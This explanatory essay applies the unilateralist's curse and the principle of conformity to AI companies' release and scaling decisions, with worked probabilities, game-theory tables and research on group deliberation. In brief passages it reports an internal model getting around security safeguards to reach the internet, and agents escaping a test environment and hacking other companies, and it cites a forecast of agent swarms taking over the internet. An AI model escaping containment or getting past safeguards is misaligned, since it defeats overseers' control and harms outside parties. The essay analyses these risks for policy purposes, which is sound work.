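# Three ways to follow the principle of conformity, and what each asks of an AI developer

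## The problem the principle answers and what the principle says

The principle of conformity is that actors should become less likely to act alone when they all want to do good, disagree about whether some risky step would do good, and can each take the step without anyone else's agreement. Oxford researchers Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) proposed it in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* as the remedy for a statistical effect they named the unilateralist's curse. When each member of a group relies on its own estimate, the most optimistic member decides for everyone, and the group takes harmful steps too often.

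Companies that build the most capable AI models face similar choices. In April 2026, one of them, Anthropic, gave its new model Mythos Preview only to a handpicked group of technology and cybersecurity firms, because it feared the damage the model could do in general use by finding and exploiting security flaws. Its competitor OpenAI was finalizing a similar model, also for a small set of companies, according to a source quoted in Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). According to an analysis at Just Security, Google was likely to develop such capabilities too, and Chinese companies had repeatedly matched American frontier models within months. Holding Mythos back would therefore only delay the spread of such capabilities.

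Anthropic and OpenAI both chose to restrict release. But suppose five companies have the same capability. Four judge general release too dangerous, and the fifth, after equally honest work, judges it safe. If the fifth releases its model, it has in effect decided for all five, because an attacker needs only one source and the other four's caution protects nobody. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026) describes whether and how to release such models as "more than one company's responsibility".

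Bostrom and colleagues define a unilateralist situation as one in which each member of a group can undertake or spoil an initiative, whatever the other members want. The stakes can be low, as when a sports team plans a surprise party for its coach and the one player who thinks it would be more fun to tell him lets word slip. Their historical examples are more serious. In the late 1970s, staff at the *Progressive* magazine worked out the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb and published it, although the governments that knew it (probably four) had each decided to keep it secret. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, imported a dozen or two European rabbits into Australia, which many others could have done but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

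These cases illustrate the pattern but are weak evidence for it. Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether publishing the bomb's mechanism was a mistake. The argument concerns people who mean well, and Austin, who reportedly looked forward to "a spot of hunting", may have had his own pleasure in mind at least as much as the good of Australia. The case for the curse rests instead on a short piece of probability theory.

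### The model

Let N be the number of actors able to take the step, and let V* be the step's true value for the common good, which is positive if the step would make the world better and negative if it would make the world worse. V* is the same whoever takes the step, and nobody knows it. Each actor's estimate equals V* plus an error, and the errors are drawn independently from the same distribution. Let F(x) be the probability that an error is at most x. An actor who relies on its own estimate takes the step if and only if that estimate is above zero.

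Now take a harmful step, with V* below zero. An actor wrongly sees it as beneficial when its error is larger than −V*, the amount needed to lift the estimate past zero. It avoids that mistake with probability F(−V*). The step stays untaken only if all N actors avoid the mistake, and because their errors are independent, the probability of that is F(−V*) multiplied by itself N times. The chance that someone acts is therefore

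P = 1 − F(−V*)^N.

Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1, so that value is measured in units of a typical error, and suppose V* = −1. F(1) is about 0.84, so an actor alone would take this harmful step 16% of the time. With five actors, the chance that at least one takes it is 58%. Bostrom and colleagues write that the risk passes 50% at four actors, but the formula gives 49.9%. The table gives the same calculation for a milder harm and a graver one.

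| True value V* | 1 actor | 2 actors | 4 actors | 5 actors | 10 actors | 20 actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 31% | 52% | 77% | 84% | 98% | over 99% |
| −1 | 16% | 29% | 50% | 58% | 82% | 97% |
| −2 | 2% | 4% | 9% | 11% | 21% | 37% |

The bottom row is somewhat reassuring. Five actors who judge independently will usually all avoid a step whose harm is twice their typical error. They do badly with steps that are moderately harmful and hard to assess. Because harm is measured relative to the typical error, even a very large harm can be in the top row if the actors know little enough about it.

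If a step is beneficial (V* = +1), the group loses the benefit only when all five actors underestimate it badly enough to hold back, which happens about once in ten thousand times. The errors do not cancel out, because one actor can cause harm by overestimating a harmful step badly enough to take it. An earlier version of the paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), proved that P approaches 1 as N grows. The only exception is when errors have an upper limit too small to make the harmful step look good to anyone.

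The five actors all want the same thing and differ only in their estimates of how to get it, so the curse does not depend on selfishness. Self-interest would add a second way to go wrong, because a step can benefit the actor and harm everyone else. The curse does not depend on optimism either, since each actor is as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic. The bias appears only at the level of the group, because the highest estimate determines whether anyone acts. An optimistic lean in the individual estimates would raise the risk further, and Bostrom and colleagues treat that as a separate problem. A pessimistic lean could offset the curse when there are few actors, but with enough of them someone will still make a large enough mistake to act.

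The independence condition matters more. If all five companies relied on the same flawed safety test, they would all be right or all be wrong, and in the extreme case they would behave like one actor, with a risk of 16%. Real actors fall somewhere between full independence and acting as one. How well AI companies meet this and the model's other conditions is a separate question.

Economists call the same structure in auctions the winner's curse. Several bidders estimate what an object is worth, and the one with the highest estimate bids most and wins. If the average estimate is about right, the highest is too high, and the winner has overpaid. With normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1, the highest of five estimates is on average 1.16 above the true value, and the highest of twenty is 1.87 above it. Unlike a bidder, who wants a good purchase and bears the loss from a mistake,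 the unilateralist wants to serve the common good, and its mistakes harm everybody.

Bostrom and colleagues call the unilateralist's curse the "obverse" of Condorcet's jury theorem, a result from 1785. According to the theorem, if each member of a group is more likely than not to answer a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are independent, then the majority is more likely to be right than a single member, and becomes more reliable as the group grows. Five actors facing a step with V* = −1 satisfy those conditions, and each has an 84% chance of seeing that the step is harmful. A majority of them would get it wrong only about 3% of the time. If they act separately on the same information, at least one of them takes the harmful step about 58% of the time. As a group grows, its median estimate becomes more accurate but its highest estimate becomes more extreme, and in a unilateralist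 situation the highest estimate determines whether the step is taken.

The LessWrong post *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* accepts the formal result but objects to retellings that imply any group of well-meaning actors is bound to suffer the curse. The result holds for actors who naively follow their own estimates. A more reflective actor would notice that its choice matters only if everyone else has held back, and that their holding back is evidence against the step. It would then hesitate, even without speaking to anyone. This is correct, and Bostrom and colleagues say much the same, though they doubt that people can usually carry out the reasoning in full. The curse therefore comes from a particular way of deciding, and a different way can remove it. Reflection alone does not make a group reliable, however. In the post's own model, rational actors still make many mistakes, and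 a majority vote reduces them much faster.

### Spoiling

Some steps can be taken only if everyone agrees. Suppose a common safety standard has a true value of +1 and takes effect only if all five companies sign it. Each company signs if and only if its own estimate of the value is above zero, and each has a 16% chance of wrongly judging the standard harmful. The chance that at least one company refuses, and so blocks the standard, is 58%. This is the earlier calculation with the sign reversed. Here the most pessimistic actor decides for everyone, and the group does too little.

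Bostrom and colleagues call this spoiling and count it as part of the same curse. They illustrate it with a Norse myth in which the goddess of the underworld agrees to release the dead god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him. Only the giantess Þökk refuses, so Baldr stays in the underworld. They also point to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. They concede that many vetoes reflect national interest, but some may reflect an honest and unusually low estimate of what a resolution would do for the common good.

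Because of spoiling, the principle of conformity can count against caution as well as for it. An actor who holds a veto and is alone in its pessimism has the same reason to doubt its judgment as an actor who can release a dangerous model and is alone in its optimism.

### The wording of the principle

The principle applies "when acting out of concern for the common good in a unilateralist situation". An actor in that situation should reduce its likelihood of undertaking or spoiling the initiative alone to a level that "ex ante would be expected to lift the curse". By the paper's definition, a policy lifts the curse if everyone following it should be expected to remove any surplus or shortage of initiatives that the curse would otherwise produce.

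The opening condition limits the principle to actors who are trying to do what is best for all and who may be mistaken about what that is. Someone who knowingly harms others for profit has a different failing, which better statistics will not correct. Bostrom and colleagues leave fairly open what the common good consists of. In the 2013 version, it depends in part on the wellbeing of all persons and other morally significant individuals, but it need not be a simple sum.

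"Ex ante" means judged by what the actors could know before anyone learned whether the step was good. The test is how well a policy would perform on average across situations of that kind. A company therefore hasn't misapplied the principle just because the release it held back would have been harmless, and a lucky outcome doesn't vindicate a company that went ahead alone.

It is also a test of what would happen if everybody complied. A policy can therefore satisfy the definition perfectly and still achieve little if one capable actor ignores it, and the principle contains no separate instruction for an actor who expects that to happen.

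Finally, an actor who follows the rule becomes less likely to act but does not stop acting altogether. Never acting would avoid every harm but also lose every benefit. The 2013 paper gives a simple example. Each actor sees a light, green for "go ahead" and red for "don't", that is right 75% of the time. If five actors always act on green, at least one of them takes a harmful step 76% of the time, and a beneficial step almost always goes ahead. If each actor who sees green instead goes ahead with a probability of 43%, the chance of a harmful step drops to 43%, while the chance of a beneficial one drops only to 86%. When harmful and beneficial steps are equally common and matter equally, this is a clear net gain, and 43% is the best setting for five actors who can only randomize.

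Even so, the five do slightly worse than if they left the decision to any one of them, who would take harmful steps 25% of the time and beneficial ones 75%. Acting less often is a crude way to comply. Requiring a higher estimate before acting, or taking a vote, makes better use of what the actors know.

### How strong the case for it is

Bostrom and colleagues themselves raise the most awkward objection, which comes from history. Much of what people now regard as progress began with someone who defied nearly all their contemporaries. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most of the officials with access to them presumably thought leaking them would be wrong. If Ellsberg had imagined a vote among those officials and deferred to it, the papers would have stayed secret. In the 2013 version, Bostrom and colleagues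 add the example of Galileo and admit that the principle's apparent implication for him is "embarrassing".

They offer several replies. People may remember the unilateral acts that turned out well and forget a larger number that did not. The group whose views count may be wider than the group able to act; many outsiders would have voted for Ellsberg's leak. Past societies may also have deferred so heavily to authority that the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independent action. In that case the curse did good by accident, and would do harm once people became less deferential. The 2013 version adds that the good results may have been luck: if science and innovation amount to one long bet that many people joined, winning it shows little about whether the bet was wise.

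None of these replies rests on a count of cases, and the last two are hard to test. The claim that remains is modest. Bostrom and colleagues describe the case for the principle as *prima facie*, and decisive only where the curse's push toward acting alone is stronger than the existing pressure against it. So anyone who applies the principle to a particular industry has to ask whether that industry already leans toward or against acting alone.

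In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, another Oxford researcher, agreed with the argument and asked where it makes a difference, given the institutions society already has. A chemist who finds a promising drug molecule with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later stages of testing exist to catch the dangers. Markets depend on entrepreneurs who back ideas that most people think worthless. Society has built safeguards like this testing wherever it has met the problem before. Armstrong therefore expected the curse to matter most where safeguards are missing, which he thought was the case for small chances of extreme harm, poorly regulated fields, and new technologies. He named future AI as an example of all three, but expressly excluded the AI of 2016.

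### Where an actor can intervene

An actor can comply with the principle at three points between gathering evidence and acting. In collective deliberation, the actors share their data and reasoning before they judge the step. In epistemic deference, an actor revises its own estimate to allow for what its peers believe, or for the possibility that it is the most optimistic of them. Under a norm of restraint, an actor keeps its own belief, but a shared rule determines whether it may act on that belief. Bostrom and colleagues call the second approach the meta-rationality model and the third the moral deference model.

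Bostrom and colleagues do not rank any of the three above the others in all situations. They think the choice depends on how sophisticated the actors are, how far they can communicate and coordinate, and what laws and conventions already govern the decision. The 2013 version slightly favored fully shared information, calling it "ideal, when it is achievable", but the published paper omits that sentence.

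## Which decisions of an AI company the principle covers

All three ways of complying apply only when the company is in a unilateralist situation, which depends on the decision it faces. The model of the curse assumes that the actor aims at the common good, that the step has the same value whoever takes it, that one actor is enough to bring about the effect, and that the actors' errors are at least partly independent. To comply, the actor must also know that it is in such a situation. An actor can suffer the curse without knowing it, but most of the remedies that Bostrom and colleagues propose work only if the actor recognizes that others face the same choice, although it need not know who they are.

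These conditions might apply to two kinds of decision that an AI company makes. A release decision is about whether, when and to whom to make a model available. A scaling decision is about whether and how fast to train a more capable model, or to use one internally to build the next.

### Mixed motives

AI companies do not aim only at the common good. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) describes "an outright race to win market share and attract investor cash". Karpf points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a $30 trillion market when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development. OpenAI was also heading for a share sale, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), but said it would not go public that year while its safety work continued.

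*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models a company as choosing the release policy that maximizes its profit minus χ times the expected harm, where χ is the share of the harm that the company takes into account. Commercial interest may lead a company to withhold too much, because paid access brings subscriptions and usage data, or to release too much, because giving a model away can set a technical standard or undercut a competitor's product.

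To illustrate the second case with the earlier numbers, suppose each of five companies expects a private gain from going ahead, worth half a typical error. Each then acts whenever its estimate of the common good is above −0.5, whereas an altruist would require an estimate above zero. For a step with a true value of −1, the chance that a given company acts rises from 16% to 31%, and the chance that at least one of the five acts rises from 58% to 84%. If the companies made no errors, they would all reject that step but still take one with a true value of −0.3, because the private gain outweighs the harm. The principle of conformity corrects for errors, so a bar lowered by private gain needs a different remedy.

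### A race is a different problem

A race between companies can look just like the curse from outside, because in both a group goes ahead with something that is bad for everyone. For example, two labs might each choose whether to slow work on more capable models or continue at full speed. In this illustration, the first number in each cell is the outcome's value to lab A, and the second is its value to lab B.

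| | B slows | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A continues** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows, A gets 4 by continuing and 3 by slowing. If B continues, A gets 1 by continuing and 0 by slowing. So A continues whatever B does, and B reasons the same way. Both end up with 1, when they could have had 3 if both had slowed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

A race between two labs differs from the unilateralist's curse because neither lab has misjudged anything. In the curse, two well-meaning labs would share a single payoff, the common good, but disagree about its size, and the more optimistic lab would stop if it learned the true value. In the race, both labs already agree that slowing together is better than continuing together, so better information would not change what they do.

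In July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described the American labs as facing a prisoner's dilemma: AI may be safer if everyone slows together, but a lab or country that slows alone risks commercial, strategic and technological defeat. The article followed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement in which 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. They wrote that competition puts heavy pressure on companies and countries not to slow down alone. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, according to the blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Jason Wolfe, a signatory from OpenAI, added that competition rewards whoever is willing to move fastest and accept the most risk. This is also a selection effect,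 but it favors willingness to take risks, whereas the unilateralist's curse favors optimism.

These are the views of people who know the industry well, and the signatories include chief scientists at several companies. But the description is also convenient for a company that wants to continue, and later events only partly fit it. In September 2026 OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorized internet access. In November Anthropic put off pre-training, the first main stage of building its next model, until at least January. According to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026), Amodei stressed that no incident had prompted the decision, and both companies have acknowledged that slowing down hurts them competitively. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed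 limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial". A lab with the payoffs in the table would not have delayed. Either a delay of a few weeks hurts a company less than the table implies, or the companies care enough about the common good to accept some loss for it.

A developer can also have an unselfish reason to continue. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if its models' capabilities far outstripped safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* cites an executive's explanation that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues more fully that if one developer paused while others went on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, the paused developer would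 lose its ability to do safety research, and the world could end up less safe.

In the table's terms, suppose both labs care only about the common good. The outcome is worth 3 if both slow, 1 if both continue, and 0 if only one slows. Each lab now wants to do whatever the other does. Game theorists call this an assurance game, and it is easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma because a lab that can see its rival slowing will want to slow too. Anthropic has made some similarly conditional commitments, which apply where it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same.

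The principle of conformity does not change the payoffs in a race. If a company believes slowing is best for all but continues because it would lose by slowing alone, it has no mistaken belief to correct. The principle does apply to an estimate within the assurance game, which is whether slowing alone is worse than continuing together. That is a disputed question of fact, and Anthropic itself writes that the situation it fears has not yet arisen. A company that overestimates the danger of falling behind will continue when it should slow, and it has a commercial reason to overestimate that danger.

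### Whether it matters who acts

The value of a scaling step probably depends on who takes it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risks of AI depend heavily on its builders' choices, such as how carefully they train a model, what safeguards they add, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. Part of his case for founding Anthropic was that a careful company's presence could lower the total risk. He says a company has more influence over the others when it leads, but concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

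If Amodei is right, the value of training a more capable model depends on which company trains it. Suppose the model is worth +0.5 if one careful company trains it and −1 if any of four others does. The chance that at least one of the four goes ahead by mistake is still 50%, so the unilateralist's curse remains. But the careful company can infer less from the others' restraint, because they may have held back after judging their own safeguards inadequate, which is little evidence about the quality of the careful company's safeguards.

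However, any company can consider itself the careful one. Its belief that it would do better than its rivals is also an estimate with some error, and the company has a stake in the answer. A company that claims the exception should therefore be able to point to a difference that outsiders can check.

Who acts matters less when a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer. The developer's care affects what it publishes, but skilled users can remove the safeguards afterwards.

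### What a company can take back

Publishing weights also meets the condition that one actor is enough. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes model access as a spectrum from internal use, through hosted services, to full publication, and places the critical boundary where the weights become public. After that, users can copy, modify and redistribute the model without the developer seeing it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this step irreversible because nobody can recall all the copies or make users install a correction.

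Many companies can take this step, or soon will be able to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the leading open ones on prominent benchmarks. The gap was four to seven months in cybersecurity tests that the UK's AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 (cited by Commey). A short gap increases the number of potential unilateralists, but it also lowers the stakes of each decision. If a rival would publish comparable weights in six months anyway, a company that publishes today mostly brings the effects forward by six months.

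A company that offers a model through its own service keeps more control, because it can monitor use, refuse requests, close accounts, correct a fault for every user at once, or withdraw the model. One careless company can still undo the caution of the rest, but only until it notices the problem and responds. Bostrom and colleagues expect a milder form of the curse for reversible steps. Undoing a mistake still takes resources, and harm may occur before anyone sees the problem. Withdrawal may also be incomplete, because a competitor can train its own model on the hosted model's outputs before the company withdraws it.

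Hosted access can serve as a trial before a company publishes a model's weights. The Chinese company Moonshot opened hosted access to its Kimi K3 model on July 16, 2026, and published the weights eleven days later. OpenAI waited 264 days between announcing the largest version of GPT-2 and publishing it. Until the weights are out, a company can learn what others think and change its mind.

The decision to start a training run fits the model worst. Training gives no outsider access to anything, the company can stop it partway, and its effect on the pace of AI development builds up over many runs at several companies. A scaling decision is also rarely a single yes or no. Anthropic, for example, is trying out a rule that after training a model that "advances the frontier" it will wait 14 days before using it for research on improving future models. The rule concerns internal use and timing, and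 a company could reasonably choose a wait of 5 days or 50.

One important exception is an accident in which agents escape, because one company's decision to build or test a model can be enough to harm outsiders, even without a release. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The main driver was a research model that OpenAI used only internally. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) fears that a similar swarm of more capable agents could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, within 6 to 12 months, though this timing is his personal forecast.

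### Whom withholding delays

So far holding back has looked like the safe default, with release as the step that needs justifying. Commey's welfare model tests that assumption for a company that already has a model useful for both attack and defense. It compares four policies:

- controlled access through the company's own service;
- early access for selected defenders, followed by publication of the weights;
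- immediate publication with safeguards, which skilled users can remove;
- immediate publication with minimal restrictions.

While the company withholds the weights, sophisticated adversaries and ordinary defenders can each obtain a substitute, for instance through theft or a competitor's release. Opportunistic attackers lack such routes, and their number grows as access becomes easier. Social welfare is the benefit of access minus the harm, both discounted over time, minus a one-time deduction for irreversible losses.

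If a group finds substitutes at an average rate of λ per year, the chance that it has one after t years is 1 − e^(−λt). In the baseline, Commey sets λ at 0.95 for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders. After a year of withholding, adversaries have a substitute with a probability of 61% and defenders with a probability of 50%. Immediate publication would have given both groups the model for certain, a gain of 39 percentage points for adversaries and 50 for defenders. If the model is equally useful to both, withholding it has held back the defenders more. If the two rates were swapped, it would have held back the adversaries more.

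Whether to publish also depends on opportunistic misuse and irreversible losses. At the baseline, the best policy is to give selected defenders access for 1.72 years before publication. Immediate publication with safeguards is a close second, controlled access third and minimal restrictions last. Commey then varied thirteen inputs together across 2,048 combinations. Publication with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, early access for defenders in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimal restrictions in 6.8%. Controlled access was best in 2.5% of the combinations with the least opportunistic misuse and 38.2% of those with the most.

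The percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose for the inputs. The share for controlled access rises to 32.3% with wider ranges and falls to 7.7% with narrower ones. The inputs are illustrative assumptions, so the shares are not probabilities that a policy is right.

Early access helps on its own only if the chosen defenders put protections in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the weights become public. Under the baseline assumptions, the chance of that is about 72%. In one of Commey's examples, where defenders are slow and adversaries fast, even a year of early access succeeds only 11% of the time. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview to selected firms resembles the first stage of this policy, and its value also depends on how quickly defenders act compared with adversaries.

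Commey assumes a single planner who knows all the inputs, so the model cannot test the curse directly. But it shows that the true value of a release depends on many unmeasured quantities. Honest companies could estimate these differently and so disagree about whether to publish. The results also give a company a reason not to treat its rivals' silence as proof that release is harmful, since the rivals may have overlooked how withholding a release delays defenders.

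### Independent errors and hidden decisions

AI companies' errors are partly correlated because the companies read the same research and learn from the same incidents. But their methods differ, and Anthropic writes that one developer's view of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's". Estimates of the overall danger diverge even more. In a comment that thezvi reproduces, Nate Soares of the research institute MIRI describes experts as split between those who put the chance that AI destroys civilization at 2–20% and those who put it above 90%. This is one participant's description, not a survey. A gap of that size probably reflects different ways of reasoning as well as random error.

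Partly correlated errors weaken the curse but don't remove it. In the earlier example of five companies, now with a step whose true value is −1, a correlation of 0.5 between any two companies' errors lowers the chance that at least one takes the harmful step from 58% to 41%. With only one company, the chance would be 16%, so most of the added risk remains.

A company usually knows when it faces a release decision that others face too, because rivals announce their models and outsiders test them. But if nobody has released a certain capability, the company cannot easily tell whether the others judged it too dangerous or simply don't have it. The lack of a release is evidence against releasing it only if they judged it too dangerous.

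Scaling decisions are even harder to observe. Rivals know about Anthropic's delay because Amodei announced it, and they would have trouble checking that it happened. Wolfe, the OpenAI signatory, wants more openness in the United States about training, internal use and the pace of progress, so that the public and policymakers can make informed democratic decisions. The same openness would help rivals, who may otherwise know that other companies face the same choice but not what they have decided.

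### When the step is a joint slowdown

A joint slowdown, such as Amodei's proposal to limit the rate of progress, needs coordination across the industry and eventually between governments. If it works only when every leading company takes part, a single company can act unilaterally by continuing at full speed, just as one can block a common safety standard by refusing it. Under the principle, the company most pessimistic about the slowdown should then become less willing to hold out alone. A company that slows down by itself neither brings about the joint slowdown nor stops the others from continuing, so its rivals cannot use the principle to call it a unilateralist. In practice, a joint slowdown seldom strictly requires every leading company, since a slowdown by most of them might still gain some time.

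The table compares the types of decision. It leaves out motive, which is mixed in every row.

| Decision | Same value whoever acts? | One company enough? | Errors partly independent? | Company knows its situation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing weights | Largely | Yes | Yes | Mostly, though restraint is hard to see |
| Opening hosted access | Partly; safeguards differ | Yes, until the company withdraws it | Yes | Mostly, though restraint is hard to see |
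| Training a more capable model or using it internally | No | Only for serious accidents | Yes | In general, but not what others decide |
| Continuing during a joint slowdown | Partly | Yes, if the slowdown needs everyone | Yes | Only if companies can check on each other |

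## Pooling judgments by collective deliberation

In collective deliberation, the actors share their data and reasoning before they judge the step. This is meant to remove the disagreement before anyone acts on it. Bostrom and colleagues call it "a first line of defense" against the curse. If five companies study the same evidence and arrive at the same estimate, no company is more optimistic than the rest and able to decide for everyone.

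A vote, by contrast, counts judgments that people have already formed. Suppose five companies separately estimate the value of releasing a model at +0.3, +0.2, +0.1, −1.8 and −2.5. They would vote three to two for release, although the average estimate is −0.74, because the vote counts three nearly indifferent supporters the same way as two opponents who expect serious harm. Averaging the estimates would take the size of the expected harm into account. In deliberation, the opponents also explain what worries them. If their test showed that the model helps novices make a pathogen, the other three companies can repeat it. Those three may end up more pessimistic than the original average, or they may show that the test was faulty.

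### What pooling can achieve

In the ideal case, the actors pool everything they know and act on their best joint estimate. If their errors are independent and equally large, that estimate is the average of their individual estimates, as Bostrom and colleagues point out in a note to the 2013 version.

Averaging works because independent errors partly cancel. With N estimates, the typical error of the average is 1/√N of the typical error of one, so for five companies it shrinks from 1 to about 0.45. If a step is worth −1, the five approve it only when their average estimate is too high by more than 1, which is 2.24 times the typical error of the average. That happens 1.3% of the time. If the five act separately, the chance that at least one takes the step is 58%.

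Pooling makes the group miss some good steps, but this loss is small compared with the harm that pooling avoids. If a step is worth +1, the pooled estimate has a 1.3% chance of wrongly being negative, whereas five companies acting separately would almost never all hold back.

Sharing reasons can improve on a plain average. Suppose one of the five companies has tested the model for months and has a typical error of only 0.5. If the five decide by plain average, they approve the harmful step 0.8% of the time. If the others can see how good that company's tests are and weight its estimate accordingly, the figure falls to 0.2%.

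These results depend heavily on errors being independent, but AI companies' errors are partly correlated. Averaging cannot remove a mistake that every company makes. If ρ is the correlation between any two companies' errors, the variance of the average across N companies is ρ + (1 − ρ)/N. With ρ = 0.5 and five companies, the typical error is 0.77, compared with 0.45 if the errors were independent. The table shows how often pooling leads companies to approve a step worth −1.

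| Companies pooling | Independent errors | Errors correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 8% | 12% |
| 5 | 1.3% | 10% |
| 20 | under 0.001% | 8% |

With correlated errors, five companies that pool their judgments are still much safer than five that act separately, whose risk is 41%. But adding companies soon stops helping, and the risk stays just under 8% however many join, because half of the error variance is common to all of them.

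The five companies would gain more from adding an assessor who uses a different method than from adding another company like themselves. Suppose they add one outside assessor whose typical error is as large as any company's but independent of theirs. If they weight the assessor's estimate correctly, the risk falls from 10% to 5%, which is lower than they could get it by adding any number of similar companies. This is a good argument for including evaluators who design their own tests, but a weaker one for including evaluators who rerun a company's tests.

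The arithmetic also assumes that deliberation ends in a single estimate, but Bostrom and colleagues write that disagreement about a project's value often persists after thorough briefing and joint discussion. Even a little disagreement brings the curse back. Suppose the five companies share everything, but each interprets the common evidence differently, adding an independent error half as large as the original one. Each company is now more accurate and would take the harmful step only 7% of the time. But the chance that at least one of the five takes it is about 22%, higher than if the decision were left to a single company that had consulted nobody. When disagreement remains after discussion, the companies need another way to settle who may act.

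### How real groups deliberate

Experiments suggest that groups often fail to use what their members know. Garold Stasser and William Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student president, one of whom they had written to be clearly the strongest. When every member read the complete profiles, 83% of the groups chose that candidate. In other groups, each member saw only some of the strongest candidate's good points, though the four together had all of them. These groups could have pieced together the complete profile by talking, but only about 18% chose the strongest candidate. Discussion mostly confirmed the preferences members already had.

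Probability partly explains this. Suppose each member of a group of five has a 25% chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact that all five know then has a 76% chance of coming up (1 − 0.75⁵), compared with 25% for a fact that only one of them knows. Discussion therefore tends to repeat what everyone already knew, even though the reason to hold it is to share the facts that only one member knows.

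The effect is robust. Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod (2012), in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making*, combined 65 studies of this kind. Groups with scattered information were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had full information. Most of the tasks were short and had little at stake, so engineers who exchange written reports over several weeks should do better. But the most important facts about an AI model are often known to only one participant, and groups tend to overlook such facts. For example, one company may have seen an agent escape its test environment while the others have seen nothing unusual.

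People also misstate their views to fit in. In a classic experiment described in *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, Solomon Asch (1956) placed one student among several actors who, on some trials, all gave the same wrong answer about which of three lines matched a fourth. Students gave the wrong answer too on about 37% of those trials, though people who judged the lines alone almost never made a mistake. If companies behave similarly, a developer with an unexplained test result may keep quiet once its peers have called a model safe.

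A developer also has commercial reasons to misstate its views. It might exaggerate a danger so that rivals hold back, or hide a danger in its own model to avoid having to wait. The pooling arithmetic assumes honest reports, so among competitors, evidence that others can check is much more useful than a stated opinion.

Deliberation can also work well. In *Aggregated Knowledge from a Small Number of Debates Outperforms the Wisdom of Large Crowds* (2018), Joaquin Navajas and colleagues asked a live audience of 5,180 people general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Participants first answered alone, then agreed on answers in groups of five. The average of four group answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual ones. The questions had known numerical answers and nobody gained from a wrong one, so the task was far easier than judging an AI release.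 The design is still instructive because the groups talked separately and the researchers combined their answers afterwards, so a mistake in one group could not spread to the others.

This suggests that companies each write down their evidence and a provisional estimate, then exchange the documents before discussing. Writing first helps keep facts that only one company knows from being lost in the discussion, and makes it harder for a company to drift toward the others' view without anyone noticing.

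### When sharing is itself the risky step

Sometimes actors cannot deliberate together without doing the thing they are deliberating about. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realized that a chain reaction in uranium could produce an enormously powerful bomb. He first resolved to tell nobody, but after war broke out he confided in colleagues because he thought the Germans were probably working on such a bomb. Bostrom and colleagues write that this set off the British atomic bomb project. Rotblat later decided that he had overestimated the German threat. Consulting his colleagues might have corrected that estimate, but it also risked starting a bomb project.

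Outsiders face the same obstacle. Bostrom and colleagues imagine that a few scientists have accidentally made an airborne form of HIV and must decide whether to publish. Outsiders cannot judge the question properly without knowing what the scientists know, and telling them everything would amount to publishing.

For an AI company, the danger of sharing information depends on what it shares. Reporting whether a model passed a test for dangerous capabilities reveals little. Sharing a working method for getting around the model's safeguards reveals more. The most difficult case is a technique that speeds up AI research, because if a company shows rivals how it doubled its pace so that they can judge whether doubling is wise, they also learn how to do it.

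Deliberation also takes time, and the parties may not be able to identify each other. A company can name its leading rivals but may not know which smaller developers are close to the same capability.

### What deliberation asks of a company

Before releasing a model, a company would have to share its case for release with its rivals, or with an intermediary they all trust. That case would include its tests for dangerous capabilities, including the ones the model failed, the incidents it saw during training and internal use, and its argument that the safeguards are good enough. The company would then have to wait for the others to reply, and be willing to change its mind. Publishing the same information on launch day would inform the public but do nothing about the unilateralist's curse, because the company would already have acted.

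The wait need not be long. The eleven days between the start of hosted access to Kimi K3 and the publication of its weights would have allowed a short exchange, at least about the results of tests that rivals could run themselves.

A scaling decision requires more sensitive disclosures. Others can judge whether a training run is too risky only if they know roughly how large it will be, when it will start, what the company expects from it, and how much the company's current models speed up its research. These are among a company's most valuable trade secrets. The exchange would also have to continue for as long as the company kept training.

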